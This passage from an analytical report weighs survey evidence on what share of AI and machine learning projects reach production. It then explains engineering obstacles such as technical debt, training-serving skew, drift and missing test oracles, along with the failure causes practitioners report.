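Another 54 percent figure in Deloitte's report is a forecast. That share of respondents expected to have moved at least 40 percent of their experiments into production within three to six months, which Deloitte takes as a sign that the path to value is "clear and achievable". Other surveys give mixed evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. In late 2023, 47 percent of S&P Global's respondents expected to deploy generative AI within a year, and 60 percent had done so by then. The consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error in forecasts of AI's effects. In that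 survey, 32 percent of respondents had expected AI to shrink their workforce over the past year, but only 14 percent saw it happen. Managers may be better at predicting whether they will deploy AI than what effects it will have. Deloitte's forecast involves both, since moving a pilot into production depends partly on whether it works.

### Practitioners' own projects

Data scientists can count the projects they worked on more easily than they can estimate a rate for a whole company. Kalinowski and colleagues took this approach and documented it more fully than any of the commercial firms did. Researchers in Rio de Janeiro drafted the questionnaire, colleagues in Sweden reviewed it, and the team tested it on 18 doctoral students and five data scientists. From January to April 2022 they sent the link to professionals at their partner companies and posted it on social media. Of the 276 people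 who responded, 188 from 25 countries completed all four parts, and the researchers analysed only their answers.

Most of the 188 respondents, who were surveyed before ChatGPT existed, came from the researchers' countries, mainly Brazil, Turkey, Austria, Germany, Sweden and Italy. Data scientists were the largest group, and 45 percent of respondents worked for companies with at least 2,000 employees. The most common experience level was one to two years. About three quarters built models that sort cases into categories, and about as many built models that predict a number.

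Kalinowski and colleagues calculated from 169 answers that 45.27 percent of projects reached production. This is not obviously worse than Gartner's 54 percent, because it counts projects that stopped before anybody built a prototype, while Gartner's figure covers only pilots.

The reported 95 percent confidence interval for this figure is 45.11 to 45.44. An interval this narrow is not believable for 169 people and almost certainly comes from a mistake in the last step of the calculation.

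The researchers estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which assumes nothing about the shape of the data. A computer draws 169 answers at random from the 169 available, putting each one back after drawing it, so some answers come up more than once and others not at all. It averages this resample and repeats the procedure, here 1,000 times. The standard deviation s of the 1,000 averages estimates how much the average would vary from one group of 169 people to another. The 95 percent interval should therefore run about 1.96 × s either side of the original average.

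The printed interval matches 1.96 × s/√1000 instead. That smaller quantity measures how precisely 1,000 resamples estimate their own average, so it shrinks as more resamples are run. With 100,000 resamples, the interval would be ten times narrower without any new survey responses.

This can be checked with a yes-or-no question from the same survey, because a textbook formula gives the right interval directly. Of 168 respondents, 49 (29.2 percent) said their organisation followed MLOps practices, meaning ways to automate the release, monitoring and retraining of models. The standard error is √(0.292 × 0.708 / 168), or 3.5 points, so the interval should extend 6.9 points on each side. The printed interval, 28.85 to 29.30, extends 0.225 points. Multiplying that by √1000, or 31.6, gives 7.1 points, close to the textbook answer.

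The same correction raises the margin for the production rate from 0.165 to 5.2 points, giving an interval of roughly 40 to 50 percent. If the 45 percent averages each person's own rate, the corrected interval implies a standard deviation of about 35 points among those rates, which is plausible if some people had shipped everything and others nothing. The printed interval would need a standard deviation of about one point, which is implausible because someone who has worked on two projects, for example, can only have a rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent.

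Kalinowski and colleagues conclude that less than half of projects reach production. The corrected interval just includes half, so their conclusion is likely but not certain. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, and the respondents were not a random sample. Respondents with a year's experience will also have had many unfinished projects.

*Survey*, an article by the consultant Eric Siegel for the website KDnuggets, reports results from a 2023 survey of data scientists by the consultancy Rexer Analytics. Of the respondents, 32 percent said their models usually deploy. For "revolutionary" projects, which enable something the company could not do before, 22 percent said this, and 43 percent said that at least four in five fail to deploy. These percentages are shares of data scientists, not of models, and they are compatible with an average production rate of 45 percent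 if individual rates vary as much as they seem to in Kalinowski and colleagues' data.

Rexer asked separately about revolutionary projects, new models for an existing process, and updates to models already in use. None of the larger surveys separated projects by type. Updating a working model is much easier than introducing the first one, so a company's production rate depends on its mix of project types. A bank that retrains its fraud detector every quarter adds four successes a year to its record if it counts each update as a project.

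Rexer Analytics (2023), in partnership with Siegel's conference business, invited analytic professionals "of all types" to take part. The firm's earlier *2017 Data Science Survey* (2018) gives an idea of how such invitations work. The firm emailed more than 10,000 people, vendors and bloggers also promoted the survey, and 1,123 people in 91 countries took part. Even if all of them had come from the emails, only about one in nine recipients would have answered. Siegel, who persuaded Rexer to include the deployment questions, says he is promoting a book on how to get models deployed.

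### Scale and financial return

Bain, another consultancy, conducted its *Executive Survey* with 197 respondents in the third quarter of 2025. It found that 40 percent of pilots in software development moved to production at scale, compared with 32 percent in customer service and between a fifth and a third in sales, marketing and knowledge work. Bain calls these results a "counternarrative" to the idea that AI never gets past the pilot.

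These rates are lower than Gartner's 48 percent. They are encouraging only because Bain measured a later stage, production at scale, and reports that most categories were improving. The sample is too small to confirm modest improvements. For example, Bain found that 73 percent of companies used AI in software development, up from 66 percent of 184 respondents a year earlier, but chance alone could produce a difference of up to 9 points between two samples of this size.

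In Bain's results, the share of companies that succeed also falls as the test of success gets harder. Of every 100 companies, 59 were meaningfully adopting generative AI. It met or exceeded expectations in about 80 percent of cases, which would be 47 companies. Of these, 62 percent (29 companies) saw improved business results or a successful transformation, and 78 percent of those (23 companies) could point to higher revenue or lower costs. Bain's summary gives both the 80 percent and the 23 percent.

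Information Services Group (ISG), a research and advisory firm, came closest to sampling projects instead of people. Bakker's *Everyone has a pilot and a copilot* describes a study of over 1,200 use cases from 400 companies. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found 31 percent of them in full production, double the share in its 2024 study. The use cases were "highly funded" and averaged about three per company, so the sample probably misses those that firms dropped early. Some that were still pilots in 2025 may also have reached production since. ISG's press release *AI Use Cases Double Though Business Outcomes Lag Ambition* (2025) reports that the number in production more than doubled, but the number can double without any change in the share if companies try more use cases.

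In Gartner's infrastructure survey of 782 managers, conducted in November and December 2025, 28 percent of use cases fully succeeded and 20 percent failed outright. Among the managers, 77 percent had at least one success and 57 percent had at least one failure, so at least a third had both. A journalist could use the same manager as an example of AI working or failing.

In a second Gartner (2026) survey, published in September, only 22 percent of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Gartner questioned 1,303 people between January and April 2026, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of those whose organisations used AI, 44 percent said they were scaling it, up from 38 percent in 2025. Another 34 percent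 were at the pilot stage and 22 percent were experimenting.

TechInformed, a trade site, warns against comparing Gartner's 22 percent with McKinsey's 44 percent because the populations and definitions differ. The definitions probably matter more. Gartner left out small firms, which should have raised its figure. In McKinsey's survey, 54 percent of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling AI, compared with a third of smaller ones. McKinsey's percentage leaves out organisations that don't use AI, but including them would only lower it to about 39 percent. The rest of the gap may come from the difference between scaling AI and having successfully scaled it, since a company halfway through a rollout could count for McKinsey but not for Gartner.

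By October Gartner had produced a still lower figure, which Moore (2026) covered for the technology site TechRadar in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity, and savings goals*. The figure counts organisations that say they met those goals, so one outside the 3 percent could still have dozens of systems in daily use.

Gartner (2025) surveyed leaders in late 2024 about how long their projects last. At organisations with high AI maturity, 45 percent said their projects stayed in production for three years or more, compared with 20 percent at low-maturity organisations. This comparison could be partly circular. In its 2024 survey, Gartner described mature organisations as ones whose use cases "stay longer in production", and if the later survey used similar criteria, organisations counted as mature partly because their projects lasted longer.

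### What the respondents could know

The table lists what each survey counted. Only the surveys in the first six rows measured the share of projects or use cases that reach production.

| Survey | Respondents and fieldwork | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2022 | 699, three countries, late 2021 | Projects going from pilot to production, average | 54% |
| Gartner, 2024 | 644, three countries, late 2023 | Projects reaching production, average | 48% |
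| S&P Global | 1,006, North America and Europe, late 2024 | Proofs of concept abandoned before production, average | 46% |
| Kalinowski and colleagues | 169 practitioners, early 2022 | Projects they worked on that reached production | 45% (about 40–50%) |
| ISG | 1,200 use cases at 400 companies, 2025 | Highly funded use cases in full production | 31% |
| Bain | 197, third quarter of 2025 | Pilots moved to production at scale | 40% in software development, 20–33% in other leading areas |
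| S&P Global | As above | Companies abandoning most projects | 42%, up from 17% |
| Deloitte | 3,235, 24 countries, August–September 2025 | Companies with at least 40% of experiments in production | 25% |
| Siegel, on the Rexer survey | Data scientists, 2023 | Those who say their models usually deploy | 32% (22% for revolutionary projects) |
| Gartner, April 2026 | 782 infrastructure managers, late 2025 | Use cases that fully succeeded, or failed outright | 28%, 20% |
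| Gartner, September 2026 | 1,303, January–April 2026 | Organisations that have scaled AI | 22% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719, 97 countries, May–June 2026 | AI-using organisations that are scaling it | 44% |

Four of the first six results imply that roughly half of projects get through. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, because different organisers asked different people. But people also tend to guess half when they don't know, and many respondents can't have known. In Gartner's September survey, 11 percent of organisations did not know what their own function had spent on AI the year before. In Rexer's survey, only 48 percent of data scientists said their organisation measured the performance of its analytic projects always or most of the time. Managers also don't hear about every abandoned prototype, and they remember a large cancelled project better than five small ones.

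None of the surveys used a random sample of projects. S&P Global's 3-point margin of error would cover chance differences between random samples, but not differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. McKinsey weights its answers by each country's share of world GDP. This stops a country with many respondents from dominating, but it can't correct for who within a country chose to reply. The samples include few firms that gave up on AI, which probably inflates the production rates. Unfinished projects lower the rates, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

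Most of the organisers also sell research or advice on the problem they are measuring. A consultancy gains little from reporting either that AI is hopeless, since clients would stop buying help with it, or that everything works, so this interest doesn't simply make the results gloomier. The reports typically describe a large group that struggles and a small one that has worked out how to succeed, such as McKinsey's 6 percent of "high performers". The survey answers may be honest, and commercial interest is more likely to affect which results the organisers put in the summary and what they recommend. Kalinowski and colleagues have no product to sell, but they advocate wider use of software engineering practices.

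Changes in wording make trends less reliable than single results. McKinsey has redefined "AI use" three times since 2017. In 2018 and 2019 a company had to have embedded AI in a business process or product, from 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one function, and since 2025 it must use AI regularly in one. Part of any rise or fall across those years comes from the changes in definition. The increase in scaling from 38 to 44 percent between 2025 and 2026 is more reliable, because Tinkoff and colleagues checked their year-on-year comparisons against the 552 people who answered both times, and the findings matched.

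### Whether a low rate is healthy screening

Davenport observes that companies run pilots partly to learn whether a technology suits a problem, which suggests a different reading of these figures. If pilots are cheap tests, companies should expect to drop many of them, and a company that never drops any may be testing too little.

Suppose a pilot costs a company $100,000 and a successful system earns $1.5 million after all later costs. If a share p of pilots succeeds, the average profit per pilot is p × $1,500,000 − $100,000, so the company breaks even when p is 100,000/1,500,000, or 6.7 percent. At Gartner's 48 percent, ten pilots would cost $1 million and bring in $7.2 million on average. Even if *Fortune*'s headline were right and only 5 percent of pilots succeeded, the company would lose just $2.5 million on a hundred pilots that cost it $10 million.

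With these numbers, a company can earn less by pursuing a high production rate. Suppose two companies each have 100 ideas whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 60 percent. One pilots every idea with a better than 6.7 percent chance. It runs about 89 pilots, a third of which succeed, and makes a profit of roughly $36 million. The other pilots only ideas with a better than 50 percent chance. It runs about 17 pilots and earns about $12 million, but it would look better at managing AI in a survey because 55 percent of its pilots succeed.

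The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the $1.5 million. If a success nets $200,000, the break-even rate is 50 percent, and a company that gets an average share of its projects into production would lose money. Costs after a pilot are easy to underestimate. Gartner (2024) listed escalating costs among the reasons for its forecast of abandoned generative AI projects.

A system can also reach production without netting $1.5 million. In Gartner's infrastructure survey, about half of use cases fell short of expected financial returns but did not fail outright. Suppose the 28 percent that fully succeeded each netted $1.5 million, and every use case needed a $100,000 pilot. The group would still make money as long as the half in the middle lost less than about $615,000 each on average. That is a large margin, but a company could use it up by keeping many mediocre systems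 running.

A bigger weakness is that breaking even is a low standard. Suppose a company runs 100 pilots, 40 of which would have made good systems, but ships only 20 of those because nobody has budgeted for the work after the pilot. It makes $20 million, far above break-even, but misses out on another $30 million. Screening is healthy only if most of the pilots that stop are ones that should. Deloitte's report suggests that often they aren't. It describes companies that can't predict which use cases will pay best, so they keep funding new pilots, which are cheap and carry little risk, instead of scaling up the ones that worked. Deloitte gives no figure for how common this is.

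S&P Global's data give some indirect evidence that companies were not abandoning more projects simply because they had become choosier. If they had, the remaining projects should have done better. But in the year that abandonment rose, the share of organisations reporting that generative AI had helped revenue growth fell from 81 to 76 percent, and the shares for cost and risk management fell by 5 and 4 points. These declines are only slightly larger than chance could produce, and newcomers to the technology may account for them.

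Companies could also do some of the screening before a pilot. In the same survey, 54 percent of organisations with below-average failure rates considered whether the data were available when choosing projects, against 42 percent of those with above-average rates. The more successful group considered 4.9 factors on average, and the other group 4.2. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and companies that consider more factors may just be better run. But checking whether the data exist costs much less than $100,000, so a pilot that stops for lack of data is a sign of poor screening, even when the company was right to stop it.

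Gartner's September survey is the best evidence for stopping weak projects firmly. "High performers", the companies that constantly track returns and regularly reallocate or discontinue weak projects, reported positive returns on 81 percent of their AI initiatives. TechInformed notes that Gartner didn't define a positive return or show that these management habits caused the difference. Part of the difference may simply be that a company that cancels its losing projects has fewer of them left to report, which raises its percentage even if the cancellations added nothing to profit.

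Judging whether companies are dropping the right pilots requires knowing what the abandoned ones would have earned. A company with many pilots could find out by putting a few of those it rejected, chosen at random, into production and comparing their returns with those of the systems it approved.

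## Why a working prototype is far from a deployed system

Some pilots stop because the idea was weak, but others stop because much of the work begins only after the model has passed its tests. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, gives the best-known account of that work. It argues that a team can build and release a learned model quickly and cheaply but will then find it difficult and expensive to maintain. The paper calls this cost technical debt, a programmers' term for the future maintenance that quick solutions create.

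The model is a small part of a deployed system, and most of the code serves the other phases of the life cycle, from data collection to monitoring. Sculley and colleagues suggest, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a mature system might be at most 5 percent machine learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which moves data in and out of ready-made packages.

A prototype needs almost none of this. One exported file of old invoices is enough to prototype the invoice model. In production, the same inputs have to arrive every day from the live billing system, and somebody has to notice when they don't.

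Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and report no data of their own. Other researchers have since measured some but not all of the problems they describe.

### Entanglement and untracked data

In well-organised software, a programmer can change one part without changing the others. A learned model is harder to divide up, because the training algorithm sets all its weights together. Suppose the invoice model uses a customer's past late payments and their credit score, which tend to be correlated. If the company stops buying credit scores and retrains the model, the weight on past payments changes too, and so do the predictions for customers whose credit scores were never a concern. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

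Even correcting an error in the data can make a model's predictions worse. For example, if a billing system has always recorded payments two days after they arrived, the model will have learned from those dates. When someone fixes the delay, every customer appears to pay two days earlier than similar customers in the training data, so the model flags too few of them.

Such changes are hard to foresee because few teams know exactly where their data come from and where they go. Standard tools can list which pieces of code depend on which others, but Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were far less common. In their example, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new ones as inputs to a model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, not knowing that the model still relies on them for some products. Problems can also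 arise when another team uses the model's predictions without telling anyone, and an improvement to the model disrupts that team's system.

An offline test uses a fixed copy of the data, so it misses problems that arise when another team changes an input. Engineers can look for these problems by retraining the model without one input at a time, which exposes inputs that add little but could still break. They can also compare the old and new models' predictions on the same cases, group by group, since an unchanged average can hide large shifts. Most of the evidence on how often such problems occur is still anecdotal, as *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) acknowledged before studying production pipelines at scale.

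### Feedback loops

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the data that will train the next version. Suppose the invoice model flags 100 customers, 60 of whom would pay late if left alone. The company sends reminders, and only 20 pay late. Next year's training data shows that most of these customers paid on time, but not that the reminders were the reason, so the retrained model stops flagging them. The company then stops sending reminders, and 60 pay late.

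A fraud detector that blocks payments has a related problem. The bank may never learn whether a blocked payment was honest, so the next training set has outcomes mainly for payments that the old model let through. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the outside world. If one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, a change to either can alter the clicks that the other learns from.

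Offline tests miss these feedback loops because the test data come from a time when nobody was acting on the new model's predictions. One way to detect the loops is to leave a small, random share of cases alone, for example by sending no reminder to one flagged customer in fifty, and compare the outcomes. The company will have a few more late invoices as a result. Sculley and colleagues support their account of the loops with reasoning and hypothetical cases, and don't estimate how common they are or how much harm they do.

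### Training-serving skew

Training-serving skew is a difference between how a team prepares data for training and how the live system prepares it. It often arises because the two jobs use separate databases and code. Programmers may calculate "payments in the last 30 days" slightly differently in each, or the training data may include a value that the company only learned after the event. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that fixing both errors still leaves a gap, because some live values are always slightly out of date.

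The usual test cannot reveal skew, because the test data come from the same offline code as the training data. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect at the food delivery company DoorDash in *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last-mile Delivery Marketplace*. Their model predicts whether a person who sees a restaurant's advertisement will place an order. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen order above a randomly chosen non-order. The model's AUC was 4.3 percent lower in live use than in offline tests.

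The engineers thought the two most likely causes were a change in customers' behaviour, since the training data were three months old, and a difference in how the live and offline systems prepared the inputs. To find out which was responsible, they scored the model on September's traffic twice, once with the inputs logged by the live system and once with inputs rebuilt by the offline code. The table compares both scores with that of the model already in use, on its own logged inputs.

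| Data used to score the new model | AUC relative to the existing model |
|---|---|
| September, inputs rebuilt offline | +2.45% |
| September, inputs logged by the live system | −1.80% |
| June, inputs rebuilt offline | +2.50% |

The two offline results were almost the same, so three months of change in the data had made little difference. The apparent improvement had become a loss because of how the inputs were prepared. Some live values were one or two days old, and others were leftovers that the system had not deleted in time. The team rebuilt the training data with the same delays as the live system and began logging the inputs most affected by leftovers, which cut the gap to 0.76 percent. With logging, engineers must wait for enough data to build up before they can train on a new input.

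This careful diagnosis covers only one model, so it cannot show how common skew is elsewhere. Automating model building does not remove the problem either. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes AI agents that write and improve training code at LinkedIn, but these agents do not handle live serving or trials on real users.

### A fraud detector in live use

A model can also perform worse than expected when its code and inputs are consistent. For example, a detector might catch 90 percent of fraud and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest payments. Because fraud is rare, the team adds fraud cases to its test data until they make up 10 percent of it, but in live use only 1 percent of payments are fraudulent.

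| Per 10,000 payments | Test data (10% fraud) | Live use (1% fraud) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraud caught | 900 | 90 |
| Honest payments wrongly flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 900/1,350 = 67% | 90/585 = 15% |
| Share of all payments judged correctly | 94.5% | 94.95% |

If s is the share of fraud caught, f the share of honest payments wrongly flagged and π the fraud rate, the share of alerts that are right is sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)). Both columns describe the same detector, and only π differs. Ordinary accuracy, in the last row, even rises slightly.

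If the bank relied on the test, where 67 percent of alerts were fraud, it would expect 135 alerts for every 90 frauds caught, but it would get 585. To bring the share back to 67 percent, the team would have to cut false alarms from 5 percent of honest payments to about 0.45 percent while catching as much fraud.

A team that knows the live fraud rate can easily detect this problem before release by putting that rate into the formula. If the team doesn't know the rate, it can run the detector in shadow mode and have investigators check a sample of the alerts.

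### Drift

The fraud rate can also change after release. This is one of three forms of drift that *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. If X is a model's inputs and Y is the outcome it predicts, the mix of inputs, P(X), can change, as when the company with the invoice model takes on many more builders as customers. The overall rate of outcomes, P(Y), can change, as when more customers of every kind pay late in a recession. The relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), can change, as when builders who used to pay late start paying early to earn a discount.

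A real case similar to the fraud example comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which uses an algorithm to estimate each patient's chance of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the algorithm's scores for more than 5 million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent.

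Over the same period, the rate of these outcomes among all patients fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, while the algorithm still caught about 48 percent of them. It flags ten of every 100 patients, so about 1.8 of those flags should have been correct at the start (48 percent of 3.8) and 1.4 at the end (48 percent of 3.0). That accounts for the whole drop. This explanation also fits the finding that retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic.

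How often models decay is less clear. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated ageing by training four standard types of model on a year of past records of hospital delays, flight delays, weather or share prices, then testing them on later records. Performance got worse over time in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and data set. That figure doesn't measure how much performance fell, and the researchers deliberately chose data without sudden changes. Some models stayed accurate for years while their data drifted. On one data set, a neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while a simpler model stayed accurate.

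Other measurements are mixed. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four later periods. Retraining helped but did not stop the decline. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), the error in forecasts of computers' processor and memory use stayed roughly constant for most of the 16 series. One machine's error jumped in the first weeks, then recovered as its data came to resemble the training data again. A fixed schedule would retrain some of these models unnecessarily and others too late.

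Teams that test on a random sample of old records cannot detect drift, because the test and training cases come from the same period. Training on older records and testing on newer ones, as Vela and colleagues did, gives some warning. After release, the most direct check is to compare predictions with outcomes, but this is often impossible when the predictions are made.

### The missing test oracle

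A test oracle is a way to know the correct output for a given input. If a program sends reminders for invoices more than thirty days old, a programmer can test it with a 31-day-old invoice and know that it must send one. A learned model can make some errors within an accepted rate, and the team needs the right answers for a sample of cases to check that rate.

Before release, a model's predictions can be checked against known outcomes in past records. After release, the outcomes may arrive late or not at all. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022), lecture notes for a Stanford course, gives one to three months as the typical period in which customers can dispute a card payment. A lender may wait many months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. Meanwhile, a failing model keeps returning predictions that look normal, which is why Huyen writes that these systems "often fail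 silently".

The common substitute for measuring a model's performance directly is to watch for changes in the data, as described in the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues warn in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that these changes are only weakly related to performance. In their example, a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave sees recorded listening fall. Subscribers may be losing interest, which means more of them will leave, or a fault may have filled some subscribers' records with zeros, which leaves those subscribers as likely to stay as before. The two look the same on a dashboard, but the first may require retraining the model and the second repairing the data.

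Leest and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating both situations and estimating the model's F1 score without using the new outcomes. One standard method assumes that the subscribers themselves have changed. When they had, its estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that the score had stayed the same. When the fault had wiped half of the records, the method was off by 0.16, so an engineer who misread the cause would have done better to assume that the score had not changed, which was off by only 0.09.

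Automatic retraining can make a model worse if the records are faulty, because the model learns from the faults. Sadeghian and colleagues compared policies for retraining, alerting staff and restoring an earlier model on 13 streams of data, and no policy was best on all of them. Faults may account for much of what monitoring tools report. Huyen quotes one executive's estimate that human error caused 80 percent of the drift his company's monitoring service detected.

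Generative AI output may have no single right answer to check against, and an agent's errors can build up over its steps. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5 percent of the serious generative AI incidents, the service returned bad output without any error message. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of all generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers took about 70 percent longer to bring the generative AI incidents under control. These differences may arise partly because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

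### Latency, cost and older systems

A prototype can take a minute to make each prediction, but a card payment or a web page needs one much sooner. DoorDash's advertising system used to calculate bids before requesting predictions, which left little time for a more complex model. Li and colleagues describe how engineers ran the two steps in parallel, which cut about 150 milliseconds from the slowest one in a thousand requests. The change also gave the prediction service about 10 percent more work, because the bidding step no longer removed some of the candidates first. Because memory was also limited, the team shortened the numerical descriptions of 6 million menu items so that the model, at 3 gigabytes, would just fit on its servers.

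Costs grow with volume, which may not be obvious from a small test. If a bank pays a supplier two cents for a general-purpose model to check one payment, a test on 5,000 payments costs $100, but checking a million payments a day costs $20,000 daily.

Older systems add further limits. A twenty-year-old billing program may update only once a night and have nowhere to store a probability. The data may also be stored in several places under different names. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a review of published deployment reports, describes a system that helps Atlanta's fire department choose buildings to inspect. Its developers had to join 12 sets of records in which the same address could be spelled differently. The review also cites an industry survey in which most companies took between 8 and 90 days to deploy a single model, and 18 percent took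 longer.

Accuracy scores measure only whether the predictions are right. A load test, which sends the system as many requests as it will receive in real use, shows whether it is fast enough and what it will cost. Connecting it to the old system early, even with a crude model, shows whether the two can work together.

### Problems that any complex software has

Much of this list also applies to ordinary software. Any large program can suffer from slow responses, wrong settings and other teams relying on its output without saying so. Even drift has an equivalent, since a rule that sends reminders after thirty days can become a bad rule when customers change their habits. Such a rule is easier to question than a model's assumptions, because anyone can read the rule, while the assumptions are encoded in the model's weights. Some ordinary programs, such as scientific simulations, also lack a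 test oracle. Entanglement through training, feedback through training data and training-serving skew are more specific to learned systems because they cannot occur without training.

Outage records suggest that most visible failures in AI systems come from problems that are not specific to AI. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning systems. According to Huyen, 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) describes 30 percent of the outages in the same analysis as "inherent to ML" and 40 percent as inherent to distributed systems, meaning software that runs across many computers. At Microsoft, serious generative AI incidents had causes that could affect any cloud service: infrastructure (27.2 percent), configuration (24.5), code bugs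 (21.5), customers' mistakes (14.1) and operators' mistakes (12.7).

These records include only failures that somebody noticed. A crashed server sets off an alarm within minutes, but a model that is slowly getting worse may never lead to an incident report, and Gap's broken model went unnoticed for years. The share of failures specific to machine learning is therefore probably higher than in the outage records, though nobody knows by how much.

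The evidence on maintenance cost is similarly incomplete. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, searched open-source projects for comments admitting to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". These made up 4.10 percent of all comments in machine learning projects, 3.95 percent in projects built on large language models and 3.23 percent in ordinary software. The machine learning rate is 1.27 times the ordinary rate, whereas an earlier study had found it to be twice the ordinary rate. They suggest that better tools have narrowed the gap, but many of the machine learning projects have also had years to mature.

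Even the smaller gap is uncertain. In a manual check of 377 flagged comments from language model projects, 44 percent turned out not to be admissions of debt. If 44 percent were also wrongly flagged in ordinary software and 56 percent in machine learning projects, the gap between those two would disappear. The method also finds only shortcuts that programmers know they have taken, so it misses the unnoticed debt that most worried Sculley and colleagues, such as a model's reliance on a column of old product numbers.

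## The causes that practitioners name

Engineers can explain how skew or drift spoils a model, but not how often such problems stop a project. Researchers and consultancies have tried to find out by asking people why their own projects failed. People most often said that, before anyone trained a model, they had misunderstood the problem, expected too much of AI or had unsuitable data.

### RAND's interviews

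RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for its 2024 report, all with at least five years' experience building models, according to the technology site TechSpot. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* puts the number from industry at over 50, and RAND interviewed university researchers separately.

RAND grouped the industry answers under five root causes, of which failures of leadership were the most common. Managers misunderstand the problem they want AI to solve, or explain it badly, so the data scientists build a good model for the wrong task. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* repeats an example from the report, in which managers ask for a model to set a product's price. They want the most profitable price, but the data scientists may look for the one that sells the most items. If each item costs $6 to make, and a shop can sell 1,000 at $8 or 500 at $12,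 the model would recommend $8, for a profit of $2,000 instead of $3,000. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because its sales predictions could be exactly right.

Many leaders also expect results in weeks when the work takes months, or move the team to another priority halfway through. One interviewee quoted in *AI Apocalypse* said that teams often deliver models at "50 percent of what they could have been". RAND advises leaders to commit each team to one problem for at least a year.

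Data problems came second. Companies often have plenty of records but collected them for another purpose, such as legal compliance. In ITPro's account, an online shop may have logged which links visitors clicked but not what else was on the screen. A model trained on that log cannot tell a product that visitors rejected from one they never saw. Interviewees also complained that data engineers, who build and maintain the supply of data, are scarce and take knowledge with them when they leave. One said that "80 percent of AI is the dirty work of data engineering". Kalinowski and colleagues' respondents said that collecting and pre-processing data took only about 34 percent of a project's effort.

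RAND calls the third cause bottom-up failure because it starts with engineers who choose the newest technique when a simple one would do. One interviewee's teams were sometimes told to apply AI to data with a few obvious patterns that some if-then rules could have captured. Those instructions came from someone above the engineers, so the case could equally count as a failure of leadership.

The remaining causes are underinvestment in infrastructure and immature technology. Some interviewees had seen models that never left the test environment because the company's production systems were incompatible with them. Others had worked on tasks that were too hard for AI, often after a sales pitch had raised their managers' hopes.

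The university researchers described different problems, partly because they generally counted a project as a success only if it produced a publication.

*Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the industry interviewees cited leadership as the primary cause of failure. Vyborov (2025), in *Why 84% of AI projects fail*, turned this into a claim that leaders cause 84 percent of failures, but the two percentages can differ. Suppose ten engineers have each seen ten projects fail, four because of their leaders, three for lack of data and three because of weak technology. All ten would name leadership as the primary cause, yet leaders would have caused only 40 of the 100 failures.

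Gradient Flow points out that most of the interviewees behind the 84 percent figure were engineers without management duties, so their answers may make leaders look worse than a mixed group's would have.

### Free-text answers and ratings

Kalinowski and colleagues asked respondents to describe the causes of failure in their own words. They counted a project as failed if it did not lead to a released product or was cancelled for not delivering the expected results. Each person could list three problems, and the researchers analysed only the most critical one, which gave 139 answers. One researcher attached a short label to each answer and sorted the labels into six categories, and three colleagues checked the work.

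Difficulty in understanding the problem was by far the most frequent label. Managing expectations and data quality came next, and they were probably close, since the paper lists them in a different order in its results than in its discussion. Answers to another question help explain why expectations ranked so high. When asked which parts of defining requirements were hardest, 67 percent of respondents chose managing customers' expectations and 57 percent chose matching the requirements to the data. About 17 percent said their projects did not document requirements at all.

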